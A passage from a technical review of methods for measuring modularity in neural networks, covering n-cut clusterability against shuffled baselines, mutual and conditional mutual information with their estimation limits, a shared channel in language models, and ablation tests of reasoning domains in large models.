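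Filan and colleagues point out this problem, but they correct for it only when they train networks to have a low n-cut. After each training step, they rescale every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias have a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of $\sqrt{2}$, and they adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. With zero biases, this gives both the original chain and the rescaled one weights of $\sqrt{2}$, $\sqrt{2}$ and 16, for a score of 0.38. The rule makes the scores comparable, but it is a convention, and a different rule that made each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal would give 0.67.

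Their main results use the trained weights as they are. For networks with batch normalisation, which divides a channel's activations by their standard deviation, they include that scaling in the edge weights. This removes part of the ambiguity from rescaling. Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself doesn't remove the rest, because rescaling also changes the weights being shuffled.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce scales as extreme as those in the example, but some training methods favour particular scales. L2 regularisation, for instance, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which depends on how each neuron is scaled. Differences in n-cut between training methods may therefore be partly due to differences in scale. One could check this by applying the $\sqrt{2}$ rule to the finished networks and recomputing the scores.

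### Comparison with shuffled weights

In their main 2021 experiments, Filan's team divided each network into 12 clusters. They then shuffled the entries of each layer's weight matrix, clustered the shuffled network, and repeated this 50 times. This null model keeps the number of large, small and zero weights in each layer but destroys their arrangement.

A test with two clusters shows why n-cuts need to be compared with those of shuffled networks. Pruned networks trained on handwritten digits had an n-cut of 0.33, meaning that on average only a sixth of each part's connection weight went to the other part, but the shuffled networks had the same n-cut. The algorithm had probably just separated early layers from late ones, since a cut between the first and second hidden layers would have an n-cut of 0.34 if every layer had the same average weight.

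The results for 12 clusters cover networks trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, and with pruning, which removes 90 per cent of the weights in a final phase of training. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

| Network and data | Training | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
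| Fully connected, digits | Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning and L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Pruning and dropout | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
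| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Pretrained | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Pretrained | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the plain fully connected networks by 1.14 and that of their shuffles by 0.98, so most of the drop came from having fewer connections. The gap between the networks and their shuffles still grew from 0.14 to 0.30, and with dropout it grew from 0.33 to 0.90. The effect of dropout is surprising, because dropout removes inputs at random during training and one might expect this to make neurons spread their weight over many inputs.

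A network's n-cut can be many standard deviations below those of its shuffles even when the network is not very separable. ResNet-50's n-cut was dozens of standard deviations below those of its shuffles, but only 1.4 per cent lower. In the fully connected networks trained with pruning and dropout, about 70 per cent of the connection weight left each cluster on average, compared with 77 per cent in their shuffles. The 2020 paper describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

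Shuffling the L1 networks lowered their n-cut from 10.06 to 2.72, which would normally mean they had become much more modular. This shows another weakness of the n-cut, which counts every part equally, however small. A few neurons with almost no connection to the rest contribute a term near zero, and shuffling a matrix with few large weights probably creates many such groups. Filan's team saw something similar in some networks trained with L2 regularisation, whose n-cut was near zero because small groups had become effectively disconnected. They retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, so the published averages exclude the near-zero scores.

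Clusterability also appears in networks trained on images of random pixels with random labels, which offer nothing meaningful to learn. With 60,000 images, too many to memorise, the pruned networks had the same n-cut as their shuffles. With 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and all ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. The average gap was 0.41, compared with 0.30 for real digits. A low n-cut relative to the shuffles is therefore weak evidence that the clusters have recognisable functions.

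Some evidence points the other way. The team also trained pruned networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. The gap was 0.72 when the network had to add the two digits, and so could process each half separately, but only 0.11 when both halves showed the same digit and the network just had to name it. With pictures of clothing, the two gaps were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35.

### Whether the clusters correspond to functions

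Hod and colleagues tested the clusters more directly. They used the same weight graph and a second graph whose edges were squared rank correlations between the neurons' activations. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change these correlations, but they do depend on the inputs. They split each cluster by layer, then compared the pieces with random groups.

To test whether unusually many pieces were important, they combined the pieces' ranks into a number that is 0.98 when the pieces behave like random groups and higher when many of them rank near the top. For clusters found from the weights of the whole network, this number was 2.13 in the fully connected digit networks and 1.50 in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also measured the average damage from ablating a piece, on a scale where 1 means the same damage as ablating a random group. This score was 1.12 in the digit networks and 0.68 in the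 VGG networks, so ablating a piece of a VGG network did less damage on average than ablating a random group.

The pieces also tended to respond to related features. In most of the networks, a single artificial image could excite a whole piece more strongly than it could a random group. But the pieces rarely specialised in particular classes, since ablating one usually produced a smaller difference between the worst-hit and least-hit classes than ablating a random group did. Clusters based on weights did about as well as clusters based on activations, so running the network on data brought no clear advantage.

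A low n-cut supports only fairly limited conclusions. If the n-cut of a fully connected network is exactly zero, no connection joins the parts, and neither part can affect the other on any input. A small positive score gives no such guarantee, as the rescaled chain shows. A score below the shuffles' scores supports the narrower claim that the layers' weight distributions alone don't explain the clustering. This makes the clusters reasonable candidates for ablation, but an inspector can't yet interpret one cluster and ignore the others.

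### Weight graphs of language models

It is unclear whether anyone has computed an n-cut for a large language model. Researchers have applied related methods to other kinds of graph. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) links neurons that are often among the most important on the same prompts. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) uses spectral clustering to group similar layers so that a model can be compressed. Neither graph measures how strongly the neurons or layers are connected.

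Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, comes closer. The parts of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, communicate through the residual stream, a shared vector that each part reads from and adds to. Many pairs of parts therefore have no weight of their own that could serve as an edge. Wang calculates one from the matrix $W$ with which one part writes to the stream and the matrix $R$ with which a later part reads from it:

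$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert}$$

The coefficient $C$ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the write and read directions match. Dividing by the norms removes the rescaling problem, but it also makes a part that writes weakly count as much as one that writes strongly.

In GPT-2 small, Wang kept the 1,051 strongest of 28,512 possible links between attention heads, judging each link against others of the same type that span the same number of layers. Wang grouped the heads with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with high modularity instead of minimising n-cut. The algorithm found five groups, and the partition was stable across ten random starts.

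One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which help the model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Replacing the group's outputs with averages removed 94.7 per cent of this copying ability, against a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Ablating only the five known heads removed 60.8 per cent, so the group found from the weights also included other heads that contribute to copying.

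This is stronger evidence of a function than the image classifiers provided, but it covers only one of the five groups. Wang chose that group because its function was already known, so the result doesn't show whether the other four have identifiable functions. The ablation result held in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but in the larger ones the group could include more than half of the heads in a layer.

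## Measuring statistical dependence between the parts

A network's weights show which parts can affect each other, but not how much their activations have in common on real inputs. To measure this, researchers run the network on many inputs and treat each part's activations as a random variable, where the randomness comes from the choice of input.

### Mutual information and conditional mutual information

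The mutual information between parts A and B is the average amount that knowing A's activations reduces uncertainty about B's:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero only if the parts are independent. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information within each value of a third variable $Z$, averaged over those values:

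$$I(A;B\mid Z) = \sum_{z} p(z)\sum_{a,b} p(a,b\mid z)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b\mid z)}{p(a\mid z)\,p(b\mid z)}$$

It is zero only if A and B are conditionally independent given $Z$, meaning that they are independent at every value of $Z$ that occurs.

In the ideal solution to Béna and Goodman's two-digit task, the 2 bits that the groups share are the parities of the two digits, so the conditional mutual information is zero if $Z$ is the pair of parities.

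Conditioning can also create dependence without any change in the groups. Suppose each group held only its own digit, so that their mutual information was zero, and let $Z$ be whether the two parities match. Once $Z$ is known, the parity of one digit determines the parity of the other, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

### What to condition on

If $Z$ is the whole input, the measured dependence between the parts is zero. A trained network normally produces the same activations every time it receives the same input, so the input determines the activations of both parts. If there is no $Z$, the measured dependence is almost always above zero for parts that receive the same input.

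Conditioning on an earlier layer that feeds both parts also gives a dependence of zero if everything that reaches the two parts passes through that layer, because its activations then determine theirs. The same happens with any $Z$ that determines even one of the parts. A useful $Z$ therefore has to leave out some of this information, for example by including only a few directions of the earlier layer.

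The conditional mutual information $I(B;C\mid Z)$ can be zero even when the parts communicate. Suppose B receives a number $Z$ and divides it by three, and C adds B's output to $Z$. Given $Z$, B's output is fixed, so $I(B;C\mid Z)$ is zero even though C relies on B.

Experimenters can also condition on a task variable, such as the correct label. If the inputs are handwritten digits, this removes the dependence that arises because both parts respond to which digit is shown, but leaves any dependence due to the thickness of the pen stroke. The experimenter can choose to count that remaining dependence as a link between the parts or to condition on stroke thickness too.

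Adding random noise to the activations keeps the measured dependence from automatically being zero when we condition on the whole input. If we add the noise to a shared earlier layer, parts that take input from the same neurons will vary together. If we add it to A alone, it can reach B only if A influences B.

Mutual information also depends on the amount of noise. If two parts carry the same normally distributed signal with a standard deviation of 1, and each has its own independent, normally distributed noise, their mutual information is 0.14 nats when the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.96 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 4.26 nats at 0.01, and infinite when there is no noise.

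| Z | What a zero would mean | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The parts share no information | Rare when both parts receive the same input |
| The whole input, or all of an earlier layer that feeds both parts | Nothing, since the answer is always zero | Hides all dependence |
| Some directions of an earlier layer | Those directions account for all the dependence | Other directions may carry shared information |
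| A task variable | The parts vary independently within each class | Other shared features remain, and conditioning can create dependence |
| The whole input, with noise added to one part | The noise does not reach the other part | The result depends on the noise, which can put the network in unusual states |

### How small is small enough

Measured values are rarely exactly zero, so a claim of approximate independence needs a bound. Pinsker's inequality turns a bound on conditional mutual information into a bound on probabilities. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If $I(A;B\mid Z) = e$ nats, then

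$$\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\text{TV}\big(p(a,b\mid Z),\ p(a\mid Z)\,p(b\mid Z)\big)\big] \le \sqrt{e/2}$$

At 0.02 nats, the true joint distribution is on average within 0.1 of the conditionally independent one. An inspector who assumes independence could be wrong by up to 0.1 about the probability of an event that involves both parts. Reducing the possible error to 0.01 requires 0.0002 nats, a hundred times less. Above 2 nats, the bound is larger than 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

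An error of 0.1 nats may be acceptable for common events, but it is too large for rare ones. Suppose A and B each do something unusual on one input in a thousand. If they were independent, both would do it together on one input in a million. If they always do it together, this happens a thousand times as often, but their mutual information is still only 0.008 nats.

A rare trigger can hide dependence even more effectively. Let A and B each output a fair random bit. The bits are independent except on a fraction $p$ of inputs, where they are equal. They therefore agree with probability $(1+p)/2$, and for small $p$ their mutual information is approximately

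$$I(A;B) \approx \frac{p^2}{2}\ \text{nats}$$

For $p = 0.01$ this is 0.00005 nats. A standard test at the 5 per cent level has an even chance of detecting the dependence when $\sqrt{N}\,p$ is about 1.96, which requires about 38,000 inputs. A trigger a hundred times rarer would require about 380 million.

On the triggered inputs, each bit determines the other, so the dependence is total. An inspector who knew the trigger could detect this with six triggered inputs, because six independent pairs of bits would all match or all differ only one time in 32. Because the trigger is rare, conditioning on it raises the average dependence across all inputs to only 0.007 nats, which would still pass a threshold of 0.02. An inspector therefore also needs to measure the dependence within particular groups of inputs. If triggered inputs later became common, the measured average would rise without any change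 to the network.

### Estimating dependence from samples

The bits in this example have only four possible combinations, but real parts have far more. Sorting the activations of 100 neurons into ten bins each gives $10^{100}$ possible patterns, so nearly every input produces a new one. If every pattern in each part occurs only once across $N$ inputs, estimating mutual information by counting frequencies gives $\ln N$, even if the parts are independent. For 60,000 images, that is about 11 nats.

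Better estimators exist, but none can guarantee that mutual information is high without assumptions about the data. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) showed that if a method's lower bound is correct at least 99 per cent of the time for every possible distribution, then with $N$ samples the bound will almost always be below $2\ln N + 5$ nats, or about 33 nats for a million samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) draws the related conclusion that the sample size must grow exponentially with the mutual information one wants to certify. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a proof that MINE, a popular neural-network estimator, needs far fewer samples. They suggest estimating the entropies separately and subtracting, which worked well in their experiments but has no guarantee.

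These results concern proving that dependence is large, but treating two parts as separate requires proving that it is small. Rare events make this difficult too. As McAllester and Stratos point out, an event with a probability of $1/N$ is missing from a sample of $N$ at least a quarter of the time, and about 37 per cent of the time for large $N$. If two parts are independent except on one input in 10,000, where they share 1,000 bits, their mutual information is about 0.07 nats. This is more than three times the threshold of 0.02, but a sample of 10,000 inputs may not include the event that causes it.

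Regression is one way to measure dependence between parts with many neurons. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) derives lower bounds on mutual information from how well one variable predicts another, and argues that these should become unreliable more slowly than direct estimates as the number of dimensions grows. Because they are lower bounds, they can show that two parts are dependent but not that they are independent.

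Conditional independence given $Z$ is harder to test. To test ordinary independence, one can shuffle the pairing of A's activations with B's and check whether the real pairing looks unusual compared with the shuffled ones. If $Z$ has only a few values, one can do this within each value. But a continuous $Z$ rarely takes the same value twice, so each value usually has only one pair of activations, which can't be shuffled.

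Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can avoid this problem without further assumptions. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5 per cent of the time for every conditionally independent distribution with a continuous $Z$, then it also detects any real dependence at most 5 per cent of the time. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) traces the problem to distributions in which A and B change greatly when $Z$ changes slightly. Tests can work if the experimenter rules out such distributions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the usual assumptions, which include smooth dependence on $Z$ and a known distribution of A given $Z$.

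Shah and Peters's test regresses A and B separately on $Z$, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. It is reliable if the regressions are accurate enough, which researchers can judge more easily than an assumption about the whole distribution. The test misses dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

Testing the errors for any kind of dependence would be worse. Suppose two neurons fluctuate independently at any given image contrast, but both fluctuate more when the contrast is high. The sizes of their errors are then correlated across images, so a sensitive enough test would wrongly detect a link between the neurons.

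### A shared channel in language models

If all the parts of a language model read from and write to a common channel, the channel's contents are an obvious candidate for $Z$. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes such a channel in several Claude models. For each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, the method finds the direction in a layer that, averaged over a thousand prompts, most directly makes the model more likely to produce that word or fragment now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any point in a text. The paper defines the J-space as the set of activations that one can build from a few of these directions.

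The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations, but it strongly affects later layers. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next processing block amplifies J-space directions roughly ten times as much as random directions, but amplifies the output directions of individual neurons about as much as random ones. The paper also identifies attention heads that copy J-space contents from one position in the text to later ones. Removing the strongest J-space directions from many layers reduced accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions to near zero, but hardly affected simple classification.

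One experiment comes close to conditioning on the channel. The researchers asked the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it. They split its internal representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and tried to change the answer by replacing one or the other with the matching part of a new concept. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. The remainder's effect disappeared when they held the relevant J-space contents fixed. For this task, the remainder's small influence seems to pass through the J-space.

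This is good evidence for a shared channel, but it doesn't establish that conditioning on the channel would make the other parts independent. The experiment measures how a representation affects the model's answer, not the dependence between two parts. The paper states that it provides no evidence that the rest of the processing consists of separate modules. At least 90 per cent of the variance lies outside the J-space, and some of that is probably shared too.

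It is also hard to choose what to hold fixed. There are more vocabulary directions than dimensions in the layer, so the directions may span the whole layer. Conditioning on an activation's position along every direction could then amount to conditioning on the whole layer, and the measured dependence would automatically be zero. Conditioning on only the few active directions avoids this, but their strengths are continuous, so the test would still need assumptions of the kind Shah and Peters's result requires.

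### Why the range of the training data matters

The choice of $Z$ is easier when experimenters generate the data and know the variables behind it. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) calls these variables sources, and calls a network modular if each neuron's activation depends on at most one source. It estimates the conditional mutual information between each neuron's activation and each source, given all the other sources. Without the conditioning, a neuron that depends on one source would also seem to depend on every source correlated with that one.

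Leaving a source out has the same effect. In one of their simulations, a recurrent network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded a single object. To an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects, neurons that encoded only the third would seem to encode a mixture of those two.

Their theorem is about linear autoencoders in which one linear map turns the sources into nonnegative activations and another recovers the sources exactly. The best of these networks minimizes a combination of squared activations and squared weights, and the theorem states when its neurons are modular.

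Suppose two uncorrelated sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ each range from −1 to 1 with a mean of zero. A neuron that encodes one source needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activation from going negative. A neuron that encodes $s_1 + s_2$ needs a constant $b = -\min(s_1 + s_2)$. The total average squared activation of two separate neurons differs from that of the mixed neuron only in the squared constants, so splitting the mixed neuron into two saves energy if $b^2 > 1^2 + 1^2$.

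If both sources sometimes equal −1 on the same input, $b$ is 2 and separate neurons are more efficient. If they never do and their sum never falls below −1, $b$ is 1 and mixing is more efficient. The two options are equally efficient when the lowest sum is about −1.41.

With correlated sources, the condition for separate neurons is that for every pair of non-zero weights $w_1$ and $w_2$,

$$\big(\min\,(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2)\big)^2 + 2\,w_1 w_2\,\langle s_1 s_2\rangle > w_1^2 + w_2^2$$

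where the minimum and the average $\langle s_1 s_2\rangle$ are taken over the data. If all four combinations of extreme values occur, this holds however strong the correlation is. If some are missing, the correlation matters. When $\langle s_1 s_2\rangle$ is 0.5, for example, the difference $s_1 - s_2$ has to reach below −1.73 instead of −1.41.

The theorem therefore predicts that a network trained on data with a different correlation between the sources will still have separate neurons for each source, as long as the extreme combinations remain. Removing those combinations can make individual neurons respond to more than one source.

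Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks, although it was a matter of degree. In one experiment, a small network received a 9-by-9 image with a single bright pixel and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in that region it was. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the training data made the network mix the two kinds of information more than adding a correlation with the same mutual information did. In a separate experiment, linear recurrent networks had to track their own position and the direction of a reward. Different neurons encoded the two variables unless the rewards were in fixed places in every room of the training data, which made some combinations of position and reward direction impossible.

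The prediction depends on the training conditions. The network trained on single pixels needed both non-negative activations and the energy penalties to separate its neurons. The theorem also assumes that the sources are recovered perfectly. In an example with four extreme combinations, one of which had a probability of 0.01, the neurons became mixed when the penalty for errors was low enough, because getting the rare combination wrong then added little to the loss. A rare combination in the training data may therefore not be enough to keep the neurons separate.

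The theorem also describes what training favours, not what happens when the inputs to a trained network change. If two neurons each encode a different source and the sources later become correlated, the mutual information between the neurons rises, but each neuron still encodes the same source. A rise in dependence therefore does not by itself show that the parts have changed what they do.

### Measuring influence instead of shared information

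When C adds B's answer to a number they both received, conditional mutual information is zero although C relies on B. An informal proposal from 2022 avoids this by intervening on B. The experimenter first runs the network normally and records how often B takes each value. In a second run, the experimenter sets B to values drawn from this record, regardless of the input, and observes how C responds. One way to write the resulting score is

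$$I(B\to C) = \sum_b p(b)\sum_c p(c\mid do(b))\,\ln\frac{p(c\mid do(b))}{\sum_{b'}p(b')\,p(c\mid do(b'))}$$

where $do(b)$ means that the experimenter has set B to $b$. The score is above zero in the example, since changing B's answer changes C's. It is zero for two unconnected parts that merely respond to the same input. To choose a cut, the proposal looks for the division of the network with the least exchange of information. It then compares this minimum with the average over all divisions.

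The most serious objection is that if the values given to B have nothing to do with the input, the network may enter states it would never reach by itself, and C's response there may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. The people who proposed this method were least sure about this choice. The method also needs to be extended to parts that span several layers and influence each other in both directions, and there are far too many ways to divide the network to try them all.

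Averaging over inputs can also hide an influence. Suppose C outputs 1 if B's bit differs from a random bit in the input, and 0 otherwise. Whichever value B's bit takes, C outputs 1 half the time, so the score is zero, even though B determines C on every input. Calculating the score for each input separately and then averaging gives the correct answer of 1 bit.

The same estimation problem arises when the parts are large. The proposal is to count frequencies over the training data and treat those data as the whole distribution. This removes sampling error by definition, but if almost every pattern occurs only once, the counts contain little information about how the parts interact.

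### Grouping by inputs and by effects

Parts that look separate because their activations differ may not have separate effects. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested this on 249 networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer, then looked for groups of similar neurons.

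Some of the measures are based on what drives the neurons, so two neurons count as similar if their activations vary together across images, or if they are sensitive to the same pixels. Others are based on the neurons' effects, so two neurons count as similar if they push the output scores in the same directions, or if changing one alters how much the other affects the error. Each of these four measures is computed with and without a correction for scale, which gives eight in total.

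Groups based on different input measures usually agreed well, as did groups based on different effect measures, but input-based and effect-based groups had little in common. The same gap appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly. The gap makes sense in an untrained network, where a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are random and unrelated, but it is less obvious that most of it should remain after training.

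The experiments may also explain why dropout lowered the n-cut in Filan and colleagues' networks. Lange and colleagues expected dropout to make their groups less distinct, but it made them much more distinct. They concluded that dropout produces near-copies of neurons, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. A group of near-copies gets a high modularity score without doing what most people would call a separate job.

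These networks are small, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that digit recognition may not divide naturally into modules. None of their measures conditions on the digit in the image, so neurons can be put in the same input-based group merely because they respond to the same digit. The measures also compare neurons only in pairs, so they can miss dependence among three or more. For example, if a third bit records whether two independent fair bits differ, any two of the three bits determine the other, even though every pair is independent.

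## Testing by ablation whether the parts do separate work

Lange and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses may still affect the output differently. A division of the network based on activations therefore needs an ablation test of each part on every task, including tasks that part should not affect.

### The damage matrix and its baseline

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each task, choose the units that seem to matter most to it.
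2. Ablate one task's units and measure the loss on every task.
3. Repeat this for the other tasks' units, and enter the losses in a damage matrix, with a row for each ablated set.
4. Ablate the same number of random units, and subtract the loss on each task from that task's column.
5. Look for double dissociations, where each of two sets harms its own task and spares the other.

Suppose that ablating A's units lowers accuracy by 30 points on task A and 18 on task B, and that ablating B's units lowers it by 14 on A and 33 on B. If ablating random units lowers accuracy by 10 points on A and 16 on B, then subtracting this baseline leaves losses of 20 on A and 2 on B for A's units, and 4 on A and 17 on B for B's units. This is a double dissociation, because each set of units mainly affects its own task. Without the baseline, the 18-point loss on B would have looked like a serious side effect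 of ablating A's units.

The subtraction is necessary because some tasks are more fragile than others. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed 8,576 random neurons, less than 1 per cent of the total, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy fell from 71 to 58 per cent on a general-knowledge exam and from 50 to 22 per cent on competition mathematics. Without a baseline, a researcher could easily have mistaken these random neurons for the model's mathematics neurons. Comparing entries within a column also gives some protection against this mistake, because they all concern the same task.

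In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used an early version of the test to look for parts within a single task. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images or sentences, using a rule that combined two simpler ones. In one task, a shape had to be both inside another shape and touching it. Like Csordás and colleagues, they trained an on-off mask over the weights to find a subnetwork that could apply one of the simpler rules while ignoring the other. They then deleted the subnetwork and checked which rule the rest of the network could still apply.

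The results mostly showed the expected pattern, but not always for both rules. When image classifiers had to judge how many shapes there were and whether they touched, the touching rule had its own small subnetwork, while the number rule seemed to involve more of the network. In three cases, including the number rule, the pattern did not differ significantly from that in networks with random weights. Lepori and colleagues also counted any accuracy below 25 per cent, the level of guessing, as 25 per cent, because differences between scores below chance are not meaningful.

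### Choosing neurons by attribution patching

One could find the neurons that matter to a task by activation patching, which ablates each neuron in turn by replacing its value with its value on another input. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that this takes one run for each component on each input. For a model with a million neurons, that is a million runs per input.

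Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. For neuron $i$, the score is

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each of the two inputs and $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The neuron needs to respond differently to the two inputs, and the answer needs to depend on that response. According to *RelP* (2025), the calculation takes only two forward passes through the network and one backward pass.

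The estimate assumes that $M$ changes linearly with the activation. If $M$ is the square of the activation, and the activation falls from 2 to 0, the true effect is 4, but the slope at the starting point gives an estimate of 8. If $M$ equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, lowering the activation from 3 to 0 has a true effect of 1, but the estimate is 0.

Both kinds of error occur. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with activation patching for the connections in a model and found a weak correlation ($R^2$ of 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a flat region hides an important connection. Its remedy is to average the slope over several points between the two inputs. The scores can also change with the sample of inputs. They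 are therefore better for making a shortlist than for deciding whether a neuron matters, and experimenters still have to check the shortlist by ablation.

### Reasoning domains in large models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind among the studies discussed here. The test used 46 tasks in four domains that follow the division of labour neuroscientists have found in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129.

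The study covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the team used attribution patching to score the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. They then selected the top 0.1 per cent, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, so the method can miss neurons that act earlier in the question.

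They then ablated the neurons chosen for one task while the model worked on another, giving those neurons the values they would have had on the alternative version of the second question. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The losses by domain were:

| Domain | Tasks | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, tasks in this domain |
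|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The separation is clear for language and formal reasoning. It is weaker for physical reasoning, and for social reasoning the differences are not statistically significant. The same-domain average of 25.9 points partly hides this variation because about two thirds of the same-domain pairs are formal tasks. Weighting the four domains equally gives 19.1 points. Han and colleagues don't report losses from ablating random neurons, so some of the 2.5 points may be general disruption. But for judging the within-domain losses, ablating other domains' neurons is arguably a stricter comparison than ablating random ones.

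The sets of neurons followed the same pattern, with an average Jaccard index of 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Ranking pairs of tasks by overlap also gave similar results across models. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.70 across pairs of models. A tau of 0.70 means that any two pairs of tasks have about an 85 per cent chance of being in the same order in both models' rankings. This is evidence that the arrangement of functions is similar across models, but the comparison doesn't match individual neurons in one model with those in another.

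Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording, so a model might use the same neurons for them for that reason alone. To check this, the team ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, a much weaker model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but failed the others, usually because it preferred the same answer to both versions of a question. Its within-domain overlap was still 2.7 times its cross-domain overlap, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. The separation between the reasoning domains therefore seems to require a model that can do the tasks.

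The control is less decisive than the paper suggests. The paper describes GPT-2's effect as an order of magnitude weaker than that of any large model, but the difference between within-domain and cross-domain overlap was 0.37 standard deviations in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models. The smallest large model is also about 200 times the size of GPT-2. An untrained copy of a large model would be a better test of how much the questions contribute.

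Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap recovered the four domains much better than grouping them by the meaning of their prompts (0.78 against 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But when the team controlled for prompt meaning, being in the same domain raised the overlap by only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when they controlled for cruder measures of prompt similarity.

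The question format may also matter. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the social tasks show two solved examples before the question. To help separate the effect of format from that of reasoning, one could check whether those three social tasks overlap more with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do.

### What the replacement value asks

The damage also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing activations. Setting a neuron to zero tests what the network can do without any output from that neuron, while setting it to its mean tests what the network can do without the neuron's information about the current input. The experimenter can also replace the neuron's activation with its value on a question that has a different answer, which tests whether the neuron can push the network towards the wrong answer.

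Han and colleagues tried all three in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the loss on tasks in other domains:

| Neurons ablated | Value from the alternative question | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
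| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The separation appears with every ablation method, but the losses are much smaller when the method only makes the neurons uninformative. Replacing the physical-reasoning neurons' activations with their averages lowers performance on other physical tasks by only 1.8 points. Misleading activations in these neurons can do more harm, but the model can mostly do the tasks without the information the neurons carry. Anyone trying to show that removing a part removes an ability would have to rely on the smaller losses.

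Replacing activations with those from the alternative question can also hide a dependence. Both versions of a physics question are equally grammatical, so neurons that handle grammar will have nearly the same activations on both. Swapping those activations changes little, even if the model needs them to read the question. Zero and mean replacement avoid this problem, and under these methods, ablating language neurons also has little effect on reasoning (0.7 and 0.6 points). The separation is therefore not just a result of the method, at least for such a small set of neurons.

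### Comparing the overlap with chance

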